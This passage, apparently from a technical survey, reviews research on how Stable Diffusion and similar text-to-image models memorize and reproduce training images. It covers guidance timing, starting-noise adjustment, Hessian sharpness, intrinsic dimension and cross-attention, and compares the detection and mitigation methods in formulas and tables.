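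The guarantees for the first step are also weak for Stable Diffusion. They hold in the limit where the starting latent contains nothing of an image, and Stable Diffusion's schedule stops short of that limit. The bound on the distance between the unprompted prediction and $\mu$ includes $e$ raised to a power that grows with the lengths of the latent and the training images. For latents of length around 100 and a mixing factor of 0.07, that power exceeds 1,000, so the bound is too loose to rule anything out. Another term, which corrects for starting from pure noise instead of a noised training image, should be a small probability but comes out above 1. The theory is a guide to what should happen, but the evidence that it does happen in Stable Diffusion comes from measurements.

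Kim and colleagues took those measurements on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using the 446 of the 500 candidate prompts whose paired training image they could still obtain. (They count 229 template cases among the 500, while Kim and No give 219. The higher figure explains Kim and No's total of 345.) They generated 20 images per prompt at a guidance scale of 7.5 and counted a prompt as memorized if at least one image had an SSCD similarity above 0.7 to the paired training image. This gave 135 memorized prompts and 311 "normal" ones.

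At the first step, the prompted prediction lay closer to the training latent for the memorized prompts, and the guided prediction lay closer to $\mu+g(x^*-\mu)$. Over the next few steps, the typical error of the prompted prediction fell sharply for memorized prompts and rose for the others. The gap between the prompted and unprompted predictions peaked early and then shrank in both groups. It was larger for memorized prompts over most of the run, so the two predictions agreed more closely for the other prompts, even though they lay further from the paired image. Stable Diffusion v2.1, RealisticVision and a sampler with added noise gave similar results.

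Two of the checks are less informative than they seem. Kim and colleagues estimated $\mu$ by averaging 4,096 of the network's own unprompted first-step predictions. Finding such predictions near this average shows that they vary little, but not whether they match the mean of the training data. The measured change in the unprompted branch also agreed with the formula, but any smooth function would, because the formula is an identity of calculus. The informative result from that check is that larger changes went with closer copies. The comparison group is also odd, because all 311 "normal" prompts come from Webster's suspects, and many reproduce a template or a training image other than the one paired with the prompt. Ordinary prompts might have given a clearer contrast.

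The emphasis on the first step seems to conflict with *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026), which finds that memorization concentrates at medium noise levels and uses experiments that swap denoisers to show that those levels contribute most to copying over a whole run. The two can be reconciled because the weights in that analysis depend only on the noisy input. Under heavy noise, no training image stands out from the input alone, but a memorized prompt can already single one out.

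### The effect of starting guidance late

If early guidance puts the memorized image into the latent, omitting that guidance should prevent the copy. Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, tested this by setting the guidance scale to zero at first, so that the sampler follows only the unprompted prediction, and switching to normal guidance later. In one example, they used the prompt "Here's What You Need to Know About St. Vincent's Apple Music Radio Show" and 50 sampling steps, spaced 20 noise levels apart. Starting guidance at $t=779$ or earlier in sampling produced the memorized image, but starting it one step later, at $t=759$, produced a new one. When they used the same prompt with different starting noise, this change occurred at a different step.

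Jain and colleagues describe this with an idea from the study of dynamical systems. The *attraction basin* of a training image $x^a$ is the set of latents and steps from which guided sampling almost always ends near that image:

$$\big\{(x,t):\;P\big(\mathcal D(x^a,\varphi(x,t,e_p))\le\epsilon\big)>1-\delta\big\}$$

Here $\varphi(x,t,e_p)$ is the image that guided sampling produces from latent $x$ at step $t$, $\mathcal D$ is a perceptual distance, and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small tolerances. They describe the basin as a funnel, wide at the start of sampling and narrow towards the end. The *transition point* is the moment the unguided run leaves the basin.

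In their plots, the text-conditional noise prediction stays large while the unguided run is in the basin and falls steeply just before the run leaves. For normal prompts it stays low and nearly flat. The posterior-mean account suggests that the fall happens because, without guidance, the latent drifts towards some other picture and $x^*$ fits it less well, which leads to the case in the top row of the table above. Eventually even the prompted branch stops predicting $x^*$, so guidance that starts after this point has no copy to amplify.

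With guidance on from the beginning, Jain and colleagues find that the text-conditional noise prediction stays large throughout, while Kim and colleagues find that the gap between the clean predictions shrinks. These findings are compatible because the gap between the noise predictions equals the gap between the clean predictions multiplied by a factor that grows from about 0.07 at the first step to about 0.6 halfway through. The clean predictions can therefore move much closer together while the noise predictions stay equally far apart.

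The basin only describes where copying happens, and it depends on the guidance scale and the sampler. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a latent is in the basin only if no change to the remaining steps, up to a set size per step, can prevent the copy. Many latents in Jain and colleagues' basin would not meet this definition, since an intervention partway through sampling can still prevent the copy.

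A model can also have basins that ordinary sampling almost never enters. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) examines small models trained on a few thousand face photographs by repeatedly adding noise to an image and removing it. After 10,000 training steps, ordinary generation produced no copies, but 9.8% of the runs with 500 such cycles ended on a training image. After 20,000 steps, the figures were 0.13% and 21%. In one example from later in training, weak noise kept runs at the same memorized face, and stronger noise made them jump to another and settle there.

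### What delaying or reversing guidance achieves

Using the transition point as a remedy requires finding it. In Stable Diffusion v2.1 fine-tuned on 10,000 LAION images, it came at $t=500$ for all prompts. In the original v1.4, it varied with prompt and noise, with examples near 800 and 650. For such models, Jain and colleagues track the magnitude of the text-conditional noise prediction with guidance off and switch guidance on after the first local minimum. If the minimum comes late, few guided steps remain and image quality suffers. They therefore also tried *opposite guidance*, which pushes the latent away from the prompt by using a negative guidance scale until the transition point. In their plots, the magnitude then falls sooner.

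The table gives their SSCD similarities to the training images and their CLIP scores, which measure how well the image fits the prompt.

| Model and prompts | Guidance | Mean similarity | 95th percentile | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2.1 fine-tuned on 10,000 images | Normal | not given | 0.650 | 0.303 |
| | Delayed | not given | 0.286 | 0.298 |
| | Opposite, then normal | not given | 0.381 | 0.302 |
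| v1.4 fine-tuned with 200 duplicated images | Normal | 0.551 | 0.798 | 0.311 |
| | Delayed | 0.287 | 0.589 | 0.302 |
| | Opposite, then normal | 0.284 | 0.692 | 0.291 |
| Original v1.4, 500 candidate prompts | Normal | 0.551 | 0.926 | 0.314 |
| | Delayed | 0.300 | 0.872 | 0.290 |
| | Opposite, then normal | 0.261 | 0.868 | 0.287 |

On the original model, the average improves a great deal, but the worst cases hardly improve. One image in twenty still scores about 0.87 or more, which normally means a near-exact copy. An older remedy that rescales cross-attention reached a similar average (0.254) on the same prompts and lowered the 95th percentile to 0.672. The rule for finding the transition point may explain the difference, because a small dip in the curve would turn guidance on while the latent is still in the basin.

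Some of the gain also comes from following the prompt less. Guidance that starts very late gives images much like those from an empty prompt, and the CLIP scores on v1.4 fall accordingly. The examples with a one-step switch are better evidence for the mechanism than the averages, because only the timing changes while the prompt, noise and network stay the same. But they are selected examples, and Jain and colleagues do not count how often the switch coincides with the fall in the curve.

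The method also needs a detector for memorized prompts, because normal prompts have no transition point to wait for. Jain and colleagues suggest either running the whole generation twice or checking the text-conditional noise prediction at the first step. They claim the method adds no computing time, but they don't count the detector.

### Choosing a better starting noise

Han, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting Initial Noise to Mitigate Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start from the observation that the transition point moves with the starting noise. They suspected that some noises lie nearer the edge of the basin, and that a smaller text-conditional noise prediction at the first step would identify them. To test this they altered the noise while leaving prompt and network alone. With $v(x)$ for the text-conditional noise prediction at the first step, their adjustment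 is

$$\tilde x_T=x_T-\tilde\gamma\,\big[v(x_T+\delta)-v(x_T)\big],\qquad \delta=\rho\,\frac{v(x_T)}{\|v(x_T)\|}$$

It measures how $v$ changes at a point a distance $\rho$ away in the direction of $v$, and moves the noise the opposite way. Han and colleagues derive it from a training technique that seeks flat regions of a loss function. The derivation assumes that $\rho$ is small, but they set it to 50, over a third of the length of the noise, so the evidence for the formula has to come from the experiments.

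In the paper's plots for Stable Diffusion v1.4, larger values of $\tilde\gamma$ lowered the first-step magnitude and made the transition point earlier for every prompt and noise shown. At the largest value, the transition point sometimes disappeared. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across different noises, because the curves compared start from the same noise and differ only in the size of the adjustment.

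They based two remedies on this. The one that needs less compute applies the adjustment twice and starts guidance at $t=900$. The other adjusts each starting noise by gradient descent until the magnitude falls below a target between 0.7 and 1.5, then uses guidance from the first step. Both remedies change the starting latent, whereas Wen and colleagues changed the prompt embedding.

On the 500 candidate prompts, adjusted noise with guidance starting between $t=900$ and 840 gave less copying at the same CLIP score than unadjusted noise with guidance starting between 780 and 720. Gradient descent gave the best trade-off of all the methods compared. With a target of 0.9, its mean SSCD similarity was 0.23. Gradient descent took 2.8 seconds per image instead of 1.85 and nearly tripled memory use.

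Wen and colleagues treated the starting noise as almost irrelevant for memorized prompts. This is roughly true when normal guidance is applied from the first step, because the pull towards $x^*$ outweighs most differences between noises. Han and colleagues showed that the network's first prediction still depends on the noise, and that a deliberate search can find noises that don't lead to the copy. These adjusted noises are no longer plain random draws, but when Han and colleagues compared 5,000 adjusted and unadjusted noises, they found only a small difference between the two distributions.

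### Oversized updates and broken copies

A guided prediction far outside the normal range, like the 15 in the example, has visible effects. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Broken Memories* that Stable Diffusion v1's default sampler, PNDM, often turns memorized prompts into damaged copies with broken textures and oversharpened edges. PNDM combines the noise predictions of the last four steps, so an extreme prediction at one step also affects later steps. DDIM, which uses only the current prediction, produces undamaged copies from the same prompts, but its intermediate predictions of the clean image also look abnormal.

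Huang and colleagues measure the length of the *latent update*, the difference between the latents before and after a step. They record its mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at every step for 50 normal prompts, and score a new run by

$$s_t=\frac{\big|\,\|x_t-x_{t+1}\|-\mu_t\big|}{\sigma_t}$$

A score above 3 counts as abnormal. For memorized prompts this usually happens at the very first step, and mostly within the first ten.

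Their mathematical explanation assumes that for a memorized prompt, the noise prediction with the prompt is many times longer than the one without it. This cannot be right, because both predictions estimate the same noise, which has a length of about 128. Even in Han and colleagues' most extreme plots, the difference between the two predictions is less than a third of that length. Kim and colleagues' update formula gives a better explanation. Early in sampling, $\gamma_t$ is so close to 1 that the update is nearly $\eta_t\,\hat x_g$, and $\hat x_g$ is oversized because guidance has overshot the training image.

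Huang and colleagues call the effect numerical instability, meaning that errors grow because the solver's steps are too large for the equation. They do not calculate the quantities that would establish this, which they consider too computationally demanding for such a network. A large update could equally be an accurate step under an unusually strong pull, and DDIM's clean copies are consistent with that explanation.

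The update is therefore little better as a detector than the text-conditional noise prediction that drives it. With one image per prompt and the first three steps on v1.4, it detected 92.2% of the candidate prompts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 91.6% for Wen and colleagues' measure. On v2.1 it did slightly worse.

The remedy works during the run, without changing the prompt or starting again. When a score becomes abnormal, the method shrinks the clean prediction to its usual length for that step. It also keeps the latent within its normal range and, in severe cases, does the same for the update. On v1.4, the share of copies fell from 57.4% to zero, while Jain and colleagues' method with opposite guidance left 9.4%. Huang and colleagues counted an image as a copy if its SSCD similarity exceeded 0.5.

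The images also fitted their prompts less well. The CLIP score, here on a scale 100 times larger, dropped from 32.3 to 29.0. Jain and colleagues' method, which Huang and colleagues criticize for straying from the prompt, scored only slightly lower, at 28.5. Huang and colleagues also claim the best image quality of all methods, but Jain and colleagues' method did better by their own measure. With detection included, Huang and colleagues' method took 1.76 seconds per image and Jain and colleagues' took 3.43.

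This result seems to conflict with Joo and colleagues' finding that length matters less than direction, because shrinking the clean prediction leaves its direction unchanged. But the cut in length is far larger here, and the method also changes the latent and the update. In the example images, severe cases kept the composition of the training image unless the method limited both the latent and the update. In mild cases, limiting both damaged the image and brought back traces of the copy.

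## The shape of the learned probability landscape around a memorized image

A memorized prompt leads almost any starting noise to the same training image, so the learned probability probably has a narrow peak at that image. The score alone cannot confirm this, because it gives only the slope at the current latent. The slope changes more quickly from one latent to the next around a narrow peak than around a broad hill.

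### Curvature and what remains undecided

The derivative of the score is the *Hessian* of the log-probability:

$$H(x_t)=\nabla^2_{x_t}\log p(x_t)$$

For Stable Diffusion, the Hessian of the log-probability is a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix. Its eigenvectors are directions in latent space, and each eigenvalue gives the curvature of the log-probability along its direction. A large negative eigenvalue means the probability falls steeply on both sides. An eigenvalue near zero means the log-probability is almost linear in that direction, and a positive one means the latent is in a dip between more probable latents.

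The Hessian also shows how much about the finished image is still undecided. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, use the identity

$$\text{Cov}[x_0\mid x_t]=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}\Big(I+(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,H(x_t)\Big)$$

The left side is the covariance of the clean latents that could have produced the noisy one. In directions where the noisy latent fully determines the clean one, the variance is zero and the eigenvalue is $-1/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$, the lowest value that an exact density allows. The more uncertainty remains in a direction, the higher the eigenvalue.

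Suppose the training data follow a Gaussian distribution with variance $s^2$ along one direction. The images vary freely along that direction when $s^2=1$ and all have the same value when $s^2=0$, as they would if the prompt allowed only one image. Noising multiplies the variance by $\bar\alpha$ and adds $1-\bar\alpha$, so the eigenvalue is $-1/(\bar\alpha s^2+1-\bar\alpha)$.

| Variance of the data, $s^2$ | $\bar\alpha=0.99$ (late) | $\bar\alpha=0.5$ | $\bar\alpha=0.01$ (early) |
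|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.01 | −50 | −1.98 | −1.01 |
| 0 | −100 | −2 | −1.01 |

Late in sampling, the probability landscape curves a hundred times more sharply along a collapsed direction than along a free one. Early in sampling, the difference is only about 1%, because the added noise accounts for nearly all the variance in both directions. At Stable Diffusion's first step, where $\bar\alpha$ is about 0.005, the difference is half a percent.

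### Sharpness with and without the prompt

Jeon, Kim and No (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes*, looked for such collapsed directions in trained networks, starting with small models. They trained one on many different handwritten 3s and 100 copies of a single 9. Every 9 it generated was the same, and the Hessian had more and larger negative eigenvalues for the 9 than for the 3s, even at the first sampling step.

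A comparison on Stable Diffusion v1.4 used 30 prompts that lead to exact copies, 30 that lead to partial copies and 30 that lead to no copies, all with the same starting noise. Stronger copying was associated with larger negative eigenvalues of the Hessian and fewer non-negative ones, at both the first and last steps. These eigenvalues can be computed without writing out the whole matrix. Automatic differentiation can multiply the Hessian by a chosen vector, and Arnoldi iteration recovers the largest eigenvalues from repeated products. For $d$ latent values and $m$ iterations, the computation grows with $m^2d$, compared with $d^3$ for a full decomposition.

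The first-step result is harder to interpret than the last-step one. Gaussian data never give a non-negative eigenvalue, so the counts must reflect either structure that the Gaussian model omits or errors in the network's derivative. Such errors are plausible because, as Jeon and colleagues note, differentiating even a well-trained network does not always give an accurate Hessian. They added a correction to the training of their small models but could not do this for Stable Diffusion.

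Eigenvalues are too expensive for routine detection, so they look for a cheaper substitute. Averaged over latents drawn from the density itself, the squared length of the score equals minus the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues:

$$\mathbb E\,\|\nabla\log p(x)\|^2=-\,\mathbb E\,\text{tr}\,H(x)$$

The sampler computes the score anyway, so this estimate of total sharpness is nearly free. The same idea gives a new reading of Wen and colleagues' metric. Write $u(x_t)$ for the score with the prompt minus the score without it, which is the text-conditional noise prediction up to a negative factor. If the noisy latents follow a Gaussian with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$ without the prompt, and $m_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ with it, then for latents drawn with the prompt

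$$\mathbb E\,\|u\|^2=\|\Sigma^{-1}(m-m_c)\|^2+\text{tr}\big[(\Sigma^{-1}-\Sigma_c^{-1})^2\,\Sigma_c\big]$$

Jeon and colleagues then assume that the means are equal and that the covariances share their eigenvectors, which leaves

$$\mathbb E\,\|u\|^2=\sum_i\frac{(\lambda_i-\lambda_{i,c})^2}{\lambda_{i,c}}$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_{i,c}$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma^{-1}$ and $\Sigma_c^{-1}$. (The paper calls them eigenvalues of the Hessians, but those are negative and would make the sum negative too.) On this reading, the metric measures how much the prompt sharpens the landscape.

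That is plausible for the late steps but not for the first one. If the data has variance 1 in every direction and the prompt allows a single image, then at Stable Diffusion's first step $\lambda_i$ is 1 and $\lambda_{i,c}$ is about 1.005, so all 16,384 terms of the sum add up to about 0.4. The simplification sets the means equal, but they differ by a vector of length about 9, which contributes about 80. The metric at the first step therefore responds almost entirely to where the prompt puts the peak, as in the posterior-mean account of Kim, Kim and Lee. At $\bar\alpha=0.99$, however, the sharpness contributes about 1.6 million and the difference in means about 16,000. Eigenvalues measured in Stable Diffusion show a similar progression. For memorized prompts, the gap between the Hessians with and without the prompt is small midway through sampling and wide at the end, while for normal prompts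 it stays near zero.

### Using the Hessian at the first step

To get a stronger signal before any denoising, Jeon and colleagues multiply $u$ by the difference between the two Hessians, $\Delta H$, and use

$$\|\Delta H(x_T)\,u(x_T)\|^2$$

as the score. The product $\Delta H\,u$ is the rate at which $u$ changes when the latent moves in the direction of $u$. In the equal-means Gaussian case, the expected value is the sum above with the fourth power in place of the square. They describe this as amplifying the sharpness gap. Amplification alone cannot improve a detector, though, because AUC and TPR at 1% FPR depend only on how the prompts are ranked. Any gain has to come from the extra weight on directions where the curvature differs most.

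They tested it on the 500 candidate prompts and 500 normal ones. With four starting noises and a single step on v1.4, the new score detected 491 candidates at a 1% false positive rate, and Wen and colleagues' metric detected 472. That threshold depends on only five of the normal prompts. The choice of normal prompts may matter more than the choice of metric. For one noise and one step, Wen and colleagues reported a true positive rate of 0.760 against their own normal prompts, but the same metric reached 0.896 in this test.

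Jeon and colleagues also search for starting noise where the new score is low. Their method, SAIL, leaves the prompt and the network alone and changes the starting latent by gradient descent on

$$\|u(x_T+\delta\,u(x_T))-u(x_T)\|^2+\alpha\|x_T\|^2$$

where $\delta$ is a small step. The first term approximates the Hessian product by comparing $u$ at two nearby latents, which avoids a costly second derivative. Han and colleagues use the same kind of difference to adjust the starting noise. The second term is meant to keep the latent probable under a Gaussian. However, the most probable single latent is all zeros, and random draws almost never come near it, since their length is about 128. SAIL therefore also stops the descent early, once the objective reaches a preset threshold.

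In plots for v1.4 and v2.0, images generated with SAIL resemble the training images less at a given CLIP score than those generated with random tokens, Wen and colleagues' embedding adjustment or attention rescaling. This does not establish that sharpness causes copying. The quantity SAIL reduces contains $u$ as a factor, so SAIL can also lower it by shrinking the text-conditional noise prediction.

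### Why sharpness has to be compared with a baseline

A sharp peak can have causes other than memorization. If the prompt asks for a black background, the background pixels should hardly vary, so the probability should be sharply curved in those directions. To measure how much this matters, Kim and Lee averaged the curvature over all latent values at the last of 50 sampling steps and used the result to detect memorized prompts, with four starting noises per prompt. Each cell gives the AUC, then the TPR at 1% FPR.

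| Score at the last step | v1.4 | v2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature with the prompt | 0.861 / 0.082 | 0.775 / 0.000 |
| Same, minus curvature without the prompt | 0.997 / 0.982 | 0.995 / 0.950 |
| Same, minus curvature in a less-trained model | 0.989 / 0.900 | 0.996 / 0.963 |
| Squared score difference, with and without the prompt | 0.997 / 0.982 | 0.997 / 0.968 |

Raw curvature is close to useless for detecting memorized images at a low false positive rate, but subtracting the curvature measured without the prompt fixes this almost completely. Kim and Lee conclude that the unprompted prediction is a baseline for how constrained any similar image would be. The remaining curvature comes from overfitting to particular training images.

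The third row supports them because its two curvatures use the same prompt and differ only in the amount of training. The less-trained models are v1.1 and v2.0. Webster had already found memorized images in v2.0, so the landscape around such images evidently keeps getting sharper after the model starts copying them.

The last row is the square of Wen and colleagues' quantity, which can be computed without a Hessian. Kim and Lee justify it with an identity from statistics. The squared score difference in each coordinate equals the difference in curvature in that coordinate when both are averaged over the prompts that could go with a given latent. The identity does not require Gaussian data or equal means. It may not hold for a single prompt, but they argue that it becomes a better approximation late in sampling, when the prompt is easier to infer from the latent.

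Hutchinson's estimator approximates the curvature by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, 16 per latent, and averaging the results. Without the final averaging over the latent, these values form a map of the copied region.

### Counting the directions in which an image can vary

*A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) measures an image's *local intrinsic dimension* rather than the steepness of the peak. This dimension is the number of independent directions in which the image can vary while remaining among those the model generates. It is zero for an exact copy and small for a template, where only a few details can vary, such as the colour of the carpet in an otherwise fixed room. A prompt adds constraints, so it can lower the dimension but never raise it.

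Ross and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memorization by comparing the model's local dimension with that of the training data. In *overfitting-driven* memorization, the model's dimension is lower than the data's. In *data-driven* memorization, both are low, so even a perfect model would reproduce the image. They illustrate both with 100 points drawn from a circle and from a single spot at its centre. One point on the circle happened to have no close neighbours, and the trained model overfitted by copying it, although the true distribution continues on both sides. The model also copied the centre, which was correct because the data there have only one value.

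Duplicates count as data-driven in this scheme. Two independent draws can coincide with positive probability only if some single image has positive probability, and the dimension at such an image is zero. Removing duplicates would therefore help, but better generalization would not. Very simple images and prompts that name one artwork, such as Hokusai's *Great Wave*, also count as data-driven.

Kim and Lee borrow the distinction but exclude duplicates from data-driven memorization, treating them as an accident of how the data were collected. The disagreement is about what the "true" distribution is. If it is whatever a web scrape returns, a shop photograph that appears 250 times is that common, and a model that reproduces it has learned the data correctly. If it is the range of pictures that could fit the caption, the model has overfitted. Because duplicates are behind so many of the copies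 found in Stable Diffusion, the classification of most of the known cases depends on which definition is used.

To estimate the model's dimension at an image $x$, Ross and colleagues use a formula called FLIPD, which several of them had developed earlier:

$$\text{FLIPD}(x)=d+(1-\bar\alpha)\Big(\text{tr}\,H(\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x)+\big\|\nabla\log p(\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x)\big\|^2\Big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of latent values, and the noise level is low. The Gaussian example shows why this formula counts free directions. At $\bar\alpha=0.99$, a free direction with eigenvalue −1 contributes 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a collapsed direction with eigenvalue −100 contributes 1 − 1 = 0. The last term vanishes at the top of a peak.

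One random vector in Hutchinson's estimator is enough to estimate the trace, so FLIPD is practical to compute on Stable Diffusion. An alternative, the normal bundle method, adds a little noise to the image $4d$ times, computes the score each time and counts the independent directions the scores span, which are the collapsed directions. For a Stable Diffusion latent, this would take 65,536 network runs, followed by a matrix decomposition whose running time grows with $d^3$, so the method was used only for small images.

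Ross and colleagues generated 50,000 small images with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and labelled the likely copies by hand. The model's estimated dimension was generally lower around copies than around other images. Where the model had copied an image exactly, the training data around it also had a low dimension, which suggests that the data caused the copying. For looser copies, only the model's dimension was low, which suggests overfitting. Simple images that were not copies also had low estimated dimensions, and dividing each estimate by the image's compressed file size removed only some of the overlap.

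An experiment on Stable Diffusion v1.5 compared 86 training images that the model reproduces exactly with about 4,250 others. The memorized images had lower dimension estimates, both with and without their captions. The estimate without captions can test an image whose caption is unknown, whereas the methods described so far all need a prompt. It is less accurate than the score difference, which separated the two groups best. Simplicity does not explain the result here, since drawings of game monsters got higher estimates despite being simpler than the memorized images. But no method for estimating the dimension of the data itself works at this scale, so the experiment does not show which kind of memorization was at work. Some estimates are also negative, which is impossible for a dimension, so only their order is informative.

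Using the dimension to reduce memorization brings no clear gain. Ross and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the tokens that lowered the dimension estimate most, and this worked about as well as choosing tokens by Wen and colleagues' metric. When they adjusted the prompt embedding to raise the dimension directly, the images sometimes filled with chaotic texture, which adds directions of variation but makes the picture useless.

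*Losing dimensions* (2024) develops a theory in which the dimensions for salient features disappear first and those for finer details later, with a distinct phase between generalization and exact copying. Templates might belong to that phase, since their composition is fixed while their colours and patterns still vary.

### The direction of the prompt's influence at low noise

A landscape is *isotropic* when its curvature is the same in every direction. The Gaussian example is nearly isotropic at $\bar\alpha=0.01$, where all eigenvalues are close to −1, but far from isotropic at 0.99. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, by Asthana and Belagiannis, argues that metrics based on length work mainly in the isotropic case, because when curvature is unequal, a small component in one direction can offset a large one in another.

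This cannot be literally right, because a squared length is a sum of squares, which cannot cancel one another. At most, variation in irrelevant directions can obscure the signal. In the experiment offered as support, Asthana and Belagiannis find that the lengths for memorized and normal prompts overlap much more at low noise, but their setup is unusual. They give the network pure noise while setting its noise-level input to almost zero. The length still separates memorized from normal prompts at low noise when the latents have actually been denoised. Kim and Lee got an AUC of 0.997 from it at the last step.

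Their new ingredient is an angle. Late in a copying run, the prediction without the prompt also leads to the memorized image, so the prompt should push in a direction the sampler is already taking. They measure this by the cosine between $u$ and the score without the prompt, and combine it with Wen and colleagues' length:

$$\mathcal M=\gamma_1\cos\!\big(u,\nabla\log p\big)\Big|_{t\approx0}+\gamma_2\,\|u\|\Big|_{t\approx T}$$

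A theorem gives a lower bound of $(1-r)/(1+r)$ for the cosine, where $r$ is an error term, so $r=0.2$ guarantees a cosine of at least about 0.67. But $r$ is small only if $u$ is already close to a positive multiple of the unprompted score. The theorem therefore nearly assumes its conclusion, so support for the cosine has to come from measurements.

Both terms use the same pure noise, so the method takes two runs of the network with the prompt and two without, and no denoising. For the cosine, the input again does not match the stated noise level, so the network's output is not the score of any density. Asthana and Belagiannis report that the alignment also appears with properly denoised latents. They suggest that the network's weights produce it almost regardless of the input, but they leave the proof to later work.

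The comparison of detectors used the same 500 candidate and 500 normal prompts as Jeon and colleagues. Each accuracy cell gives the AUC, then the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. Times are in seconds for ten prompts.

| Method | Noises per prompt | v1.4 | Time | v2.0 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of $u$ (Wen and colleagues) | 1 | 0.976 / 0.896 | 0.4 | 0.948 / 0.739 | 0.8 |
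| Hessian product (Jeon and colleagues) | 1 | 0.987 / 0.908 | 5.4 | 0.959 / 0.740 | 14.6 |
| Length and cosine (Asthana and Belagiannis) | 1 | 0.994 / 0.935 | 1.1 | 0.953 / 0.791 | 2.2 |
| Length of $u$ | 4 | 0.992 / 0.944 | 1.2 | 0.980 / 0.876 | 2.7 |
| Hessian product | 4 | 0.998 / 0.982 | 19.4 | 0.991 / 0.895 | 56.4 |
| Length and cosine | 4 | 0.999 / 0.984 | 3.4 | 0.981 / 0.890 | 7.3 |

On v1.4, the cosine is at least as useful for detection as the Hessian product and takes about a fifth of the time. On v2.0, the two are about equally useful. Using more starting noises could also improve detection. On v1.4, the plain length with four noises catches slightly more memorized prompts than the combined score with one noise, and takes 1.2 seconds compared with 1.1.

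The cosine is weak by itself, with an AUC of 0.923 on v1.4 and 0.779 on v2.0. Asthana and Belagiannis attribute the drop to the v2.0 prompts, which mostly yield partial copies. In their explanation, the parts of a partial copy that are free to vary move the peaks with and without the prompt apart, so the two directions no longer agree. Accordingly, fitting the weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ on 20 memorized prompts gave the cosine a weight of 2 for v1.4 but only 0.1 for v2.0, while the length had a weight of 1 for both. Setting both weights to 1 lowers the TPR by one to three percentage points.

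### A velocity that grows without limit

The most recent of these detectors comes from a physical description of noising. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity*, treat the data as a substance that spreads out over time. A drop that starts as a single point $x'$ must spread infinitely fast at first. Its velocity at position $x$ and time $t$ is

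$$v(x)=\frac{x-x'}{2t}$$

which grows without limit as $t$ approaches zero. A training set is a finite collection of such points. A network that exactly reverses the noising of those points must therefore learn the divergence, while one that has learned a smooth density need not. If the velocity stays moderate at the end of sampling, the network has not memorized.

Their criterion averages the squared velocity over $N$ generated samples:

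$$\Phi=-\frac{\beta}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|x_{t,i}+\nabla\log p(x_{t,i})\big\|^2$$

This quantity corresponds to the rate at which a system loses free energy in thermodynamics. It is closely related to sharpness, because the average squared score equals minus the trace of the Hessian. In the Gaussian example with $\bar\alpha=0.99$, the average squared velocity is 0 in a direction with $s^2=1$ and about 98 in a collapsed direction.

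Kim, Park and colleagues acknowledge that the test works in only one direction, since a large velocity does not prove memorization. One reason, from Ross and colleagues, is that scores must diverge at low noise whenever the data occupy fewer dimensions than the space around them. Images do, so even a model that has learned them properly should show some divergence.

$\Phi$ can test a whole network without prompts or training data, and it takes almost no computation beyond generating the samples. Kim, Park and colleagues first trained three networks on ten points from a two-dimensional Gaussian. Only the largest reproduced the points, and only its velocity kept growing up to the end. They then fine-tuned pretrained image models on subsets of different sizes. With 100 CIFAR-10 images, 99.8% of the outputs were near-copies, and with 20,000 images 0.39% were. The criterion near $t=0$ ranked the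 networks in the same order as their rates of copying. It does not identify which images a network has memorized, and an average over many samples could miss memorization in a model like Stable Diffusion, which copies only rarely.

The score for single images from v1.4 is different. It is the squared velocity with guidance minus the squared velocity without the prompt, so it requires the prompt and a complete run, here of 1,000 steps. At the last step, its AUC was 0.982, compared with 0.972 for Wen and colleagues' metric, and the TPRs were nearly equal at 0.905 and 0.909. In the same test, Wen and colleagues' metric had a lower TPR at the first step (0.771) than at the last, which is further evidence that length-based metrics do not fail at low noise.

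Kim, Park and colleagues also tried to prevent the divergence during training. They fine-tuned a face model with 100 heavily repeated images and penalized squared velocities above half the level expected for a single point. Near-copies fell from 28.53% to 0.05% of the outputs, and image quality improved. In a similar test on Stable Diffusion v1.4, copies fell from 78 of 200 images to none. These results suggest that copying depends on the divergence, but the training rule also changes which images the network learns from. When a training image exceeds the threshold, the penalty replaces the normal training signal, so the network doesn't learn from that image at that step. Wen and colleagues reduced copying just by skipping such images, so part of the effect here may have the same cause.

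## Cross-attention and the text embeddings that trigger copying

A prompt can affect the image only through the U-Net's cross-attention layers, so if a caption pulls sampling towards one training image, the attention weights in those layers are an obvious place to look for the mechanism. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines these weights in Stable Diffusion v1.4, comparing the candidate prompts from Webster's work with 500 normal prompts written by GPT-4.

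### Where the attention goes

In a normal generation, the start embedding receives on average more than 80% of the attention at every sampling step, and its share rises towards the end. This embedding is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about the picture. The attention weights at each image position must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when the position uses little of the text. Ren and colleagues conclude that the small share left for the other embeddings is enough to convey the prompt's meaning. Late in sampling even less is needed, because the main content of the picture is settled and the network is mostly removing noise.

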